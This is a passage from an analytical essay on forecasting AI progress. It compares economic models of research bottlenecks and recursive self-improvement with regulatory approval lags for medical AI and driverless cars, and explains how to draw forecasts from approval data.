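The same lag slows a fast loop more, because the AI doing the research is further behind the frontier by the time researchers are allowed to use it. A two-year lag cuts the growth rate by 57 per cent in the slower loop and by 80 per cent in the faster one. The delay to a milestone can also be longer than the lag. With k = 1, a three-month lag postpones a tenfold improvement by about six months. Lifland and Gould and Bostock found the same pattern in their more detailed models of a waiting period.

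The equation leaves out diminishing returns and assumes that the delay holds up all progress. That assumption is roughly true for a rule on internal use but false for the FDA's review of a heart-scan program, because the review doesn't stop anyone from training a better model.

### How economists treat the steps that stay slow

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, generalises Amdahl's law. He treats research as a set of tasks that people or machines can do, and uses a number, θ, to describe how badly a slow task holds back the others. At θ = 1, output is the ordinary average of the tasks, so strength at one makes up for weakness at another. At θ = −1, the case Amdahl described, the slow tasks dominate. Output is then the harmonic mean, the average that gives a car's overall speed on a journey with slow and fast stretches. Earlier estimates by Ahmadpoor and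 Jones put the median research field at about −1, though they were based on differences between people on a team, not between machines.

About a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. Jones calculates that if machines accounted for all of that third and became infinitely productive, research would go 2.25 times as fast.

Amdahl's law gives a speedup of only 1.5 for the same third of the work. Jones gets a higher figure by letting the laboratory spend the money it saves on the remaining tasks. Removing a third of the work makes the project 1.5 times as fast, and spending the whole budget on the other two-thirds makes it 1.5 times as fast again. The second gain depends on money speeding up the remaining work. Hiring more scientists may speed it up, but more money can't shorten a five-year follow-up or a 30-day comment period, so 1.5 is the better limit for projects held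 up by steps like these.

The gain is smaller still if AI can replace only some of the equipment. If half of that spending goes on microscopes, buildings and other things AI can't improve, infinitely capable AI raises the pace by just 44 per cent.

Taking over more human tasks has a much larger effect. Jones asks what it would take to make research ten times as fast when θ is −1 and people now do half the tasks. Even the most capable AI could not achieve this until it took over about half of the human tasks. If AI took over 60 per cent of them, machines would have to become 100 times as productive, but at 80 per cent they would need to become only ten times as productive. If infinitely productive AI took over 90 per cent, research could go 225 times as fast. Pure mathematics and software could therefore speed up enormously while drug development sped up only modestly.

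Those gains shrink again when the fields combine into an economy, because slow sectors hold back overall growth just as slow tasks hold back a project. Jones calls this a double bottleneck. But he points out that small accelerations compound over time. If AI raised annual productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 per cent, living standards would rise about fiftyfold in 150 years.

A bottleneck can also slow growth without stopping it. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) gives an example in which mental and physical work count equally towards output, computing power grows by about 22 per cent a year, and only people can do the physical work. After AI takes over the mental work, the economy grows by about 10 per cent a year as long as the amount of physical work stays the same. This result assumes that extra mental work can partly make up for a shortage of physical work, but it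 cannot make up for a missing regulatory approval.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models the whole economy. Investment buys computing power and better software, which let AI do more tasks, and some of the extra output is reinvested in AI. The model makes it expensive to add computing power too quickly, and users can cap the size of training runs to simulate regulation. But it does not yet include rules that might keep AI out of certain occupations, such as judge or lawyer, and it omits data shortages.

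GATE's automation dates are therefore when AI could do the work if the law allowed it. Adding an approval lag to the final dates would only partly correct them, because delayed output also delays the chip purchases it funds, so the lag has to be included in the model's feedback loop between output and chip investment.

### What the 2026 papers on self-improving AI assume

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) asks when AI progress would keep accelerating without growth in human staff or computing power. It considers shortages of researchers, of data, and of computing power for experiments, for training and for running AI researchers. Its equations for recursive self-improvement include no approval delays, although the paper says that politics and regulation could slow deployment substantially.

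They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Each extra point on the index would have to raise AI research productivity by at least 15 per cent for the acceleration to sustain itself. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents, and they think this figure has been rising.

In this model's core loop, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then improves the algorithms further, without the company selling anything. In a separate loop, capable AI earns money that buys more chips and data. Approval delays in medicine or aviation can slow only this second loop. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms but not at most other useful work.

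Amdahl's law can also apply inside the laboratory. If training depends on two algorithms and AI helps improve only one, progress speeds up and then slows as the other accounts for more and more of the training cost. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish research that AI could automate from research that it has automated, since slow adoption or regulation might keep people in their jobs.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) likewise holds computing power and human labour fixed. In its model, AI has to both take over more research tasks and do more work per chip, because neither improvement can replace the other. If AI only became more efficient, the tasks left to people would hold it back. If it only took on more tasks, the same chips would have to cover all of them.

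A self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49 per cent of his simulations. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80 per cent, and uncertainty about how fast efficiency is improving matters more than all the other inputs combined. The model leaves out possible shortages of computing power for training and experiments, so 49 per cent may be too high. But it also assumes that AI companies get no new chips, when they are buying many, which may make the figure too low.

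*From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that recursive improvement has no historical precedent to which forecasters could fit a model. Approval times are much better documented, but they are not a good substitute for the missing data.

### How to use approval times

The most common mistake with approval data is to count only the products that were approved. Suppose 100 companies each submit one product to a regulator. In the first year, the regulator approves 40 products and 30 companies give up. In the second, it approves 15 of the remaining 30 products, and the other 15 are still waiting.

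Only 40 per cent of all applicants won approval within a year, but counting just the 55 approved products raises the figure to 73 per cent and makes the regulator seem quick. The Kaplan-Meier method, which Sexton and colleagues used for Medicare coverage, handles the 15 unfinished cases correctly. But a researcher who also treats the 30 abandoned products as unfinished is assuming that they would have had the same chance of approval as the rest, and will estimate that 70 per cent of products win approval within two years, when the true figure is 55. A forecaster should count refusal and withdrawal as separate outcomes.

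The FDA's list of AI devices includes only authorised ones, so the median 510(k) review time of 151 days in 2024 covers only successful applications and does not show how many companies failed.

A median also doesn't show how long the longest waits are, and these matter more when several steps follow one another. Suppose three independent steps each take 12 months on average, with many short waits and a few very long ones, so that the median for each is about eight months. These figures assume an exponential distribution, in which the chance of finishing next month never changes. Adding the three medians gives 25 months, but the true median for all three steps is 32 months, and one product in ten takes more than 64.

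The relevant part of that distribution depends on the forecast. If many companies are trying, the fastest will determine when the first product appears. The timing of routine use depends on how long a typical product takes. A forecast for one company's product should allow for the chance that the product never gets through.

The choice of comparison can change a forecast by years. An AI tool for reading scans might resemble the average 510(k) device, a De Novo device that took more than twice as long, or Heartflow's first product, which waited nine years for a permanent billing code. Forecasters can narrow the choice by checking whether the product has a predicate, whether a billing code exists, and whether a doctor will review its output. A neural network that flies an aircraft belongs in none of these groups because no rule exists for approving it. When two groups seem equally apt, giving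 both forecasts is more honest than picking one.

Past data also can't include political changes that haven't happened yet. The FDA's national priority voucher program cut months from some reviews, then stalled after one commissioner left. California took Waymo off its freeways within days. Forecasters can give such events a probability. If there is a 10 per cent chance each year of a reform that halves the wait, the chance of at least one such reform within five years is 41 per cent. Forecasters should also allow for accidents that lengthen the wait.

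### Does medical AI need three to five more years?

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), medical AI systems that match human diagnostic accuracy in research often need another three to five years for approval, clinical integration and training before widespread deployment. The report is a review of the science written with guidance from more than 100 experts, but its only source for this figure is a 2022 Brookings Institution article.

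The range is plausible for a product on an easy route. Heartflow's second product got a permanent billing code a little over three years after clearance. A tool that fits an existing code or comes as part of a hospital's records software could spread sooner.

The five-year estimate by Bengio and colleagues looks too short for novel products. A De Novo review takes about a year, and the median wait for Medicare coverage was 5.7 years. Even if the wait is 4.4 years, the lower end of its confidence interval, the review and the wait together take up the five years before hospitals have changed how they work. The estimate also starts when a system is accurate in research, so it has to leave time for any further trial that the regulator wants.

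AI for diagnosing diabetic eye disease is a useful check on forecasts because it is one of the most successful uses. The FDA authorised the first such test, IDx-DR, in April 2018. Five years later, the search of insurance claims by Kevin Wu and colleagues found more than 10,000 uses of this kind of AI. That is real adoption, but it is small compared with the more than 30 million Americans who have diabetes. The check is rough because claims miss some use and the pandemic disrupted ordinary care in the middle of the period.

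For a new kind of medical AI that needs its own payment, about eight years is a better central guess than four for the time from accurate research results to common use, with a substantial chance of more than ten. The estimate includes one or two years for a trial and nearly seven for review and coverage. The coverage data come from devices that the FDA authorised before 2020. If Medicare's new category for software and its RAPID pathway work as intended, three to five years could become realistic for products that qualify.

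### A driverless-car forecast from 2012

In September 2012, when California's governor signed the state's driverless car law, Google co-founder Sergey Brin predicted that ordinary people would be able to use driverless cars within five years. Whether his prediction came true depends on what counts as using one.

In April 2017, Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, began inviting families near Phoenix to ride in its cars with a trained driver at the wheel. If those rides count, Brin's forecast came true five months early. If the cars must be open to the public and have no driver, it came true near Phoenix in October 2020, three years late. Waymo's paid driverless rides in San Francisco began almost six years after the forecast's deadline.

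Slow rule-making explains only part of the error in Brin's forecast. California's rules for driverless cars took effect seven months after his deadline. Arizona placed few conditions on such cars, yet the public service there was three years late. Most of that delay must have come from making the cars reliable enough and gathering the evidence that they were. Brin's forecast shows why the event being forecast needs a precise definition, though one forecast by a man promoting his own company can't establish how wrong such forecasts usually are.

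Current forecasts have the same problem. Bengio and colleagues report that experts expect deployment of driverless cars to remain "limited" in 2030 because of cultural resistance, infrastructure needs and regulatory pushback. A forecast of driverless cars' share of all driving would be easier to check. Waymo drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about 200 million, while Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year. Waymo's mileage would have to more than triple every year to reach 1 per cent of that by the middle of 2030. By that measure, "limited" is a safe forecast nationally, even if driverless taxis become common in a few cities.

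### What follows for diffusion

A forecast of diffusion should start from the date when AI can do the whole task reliably, then add the time taken by the steps that must happen in sequence for that use. For a novel medical product, these steps usually take most of a decade. An office that needs no permission can start at once, but it may still take years to change how it works. A single date for AI's arrival in the economy would leave out most of this variation.

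Long lags also mean hospitals will use old technology. If a new generation of models arrives every 150 days, a product that takes six years to reach routine use will be about 15 generations behind by then. Approved update plans can narrow the gap, but only for the changes they cover.

That gap makes today's lags a less reliable guide to later ones. As approved products fall further behind, patients and companies lose more by waiting, which strengthens the case for reform. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that settling the dispute over slow diffusion may require watching how systems that are far more capable fare against the barriers. Until then, forecasters can reasonably use measured lags for products likely to be submitted for approval in the next few years, and a much wider range for the 2030s.

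### What follows for takeoff speed

Approval delays in medicine, driving and flight should barely change a forecast of takeoff speed. They can reduce the revenue that pays for chips, but AI companies already earn large sums from software and other work that needs no approval. A forecaster who expects hospitals to take ten years to adopt AI can therefore also expect AI research to accelerate sharply within two years.

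Delays to research itself are the ones that matter here. In the illustration, a three-month delay before internal use lowers the growth rate by 18 per cent in the slower loop and by 43 per cent in the faster one.

Slow connections to the electricity grid also belong in a takeoff forecast, because research needs computing power. How much they matter depends on whether better software can make up for missing chips. Tadepalli assumes no new computing power in reaching his figure of 49 per cent, so a shortage of electricity wouldn't by itself rule out an acceleration. But his model doesn't allow for the possibility that progress depends mainly on large experiments, in which case the same shortage could slow AI a great deal. Measurements from inside the AI laboratories, such as how much research slows when a team has fewer chips, would reduce this uncertainty more than further data on the FDA.
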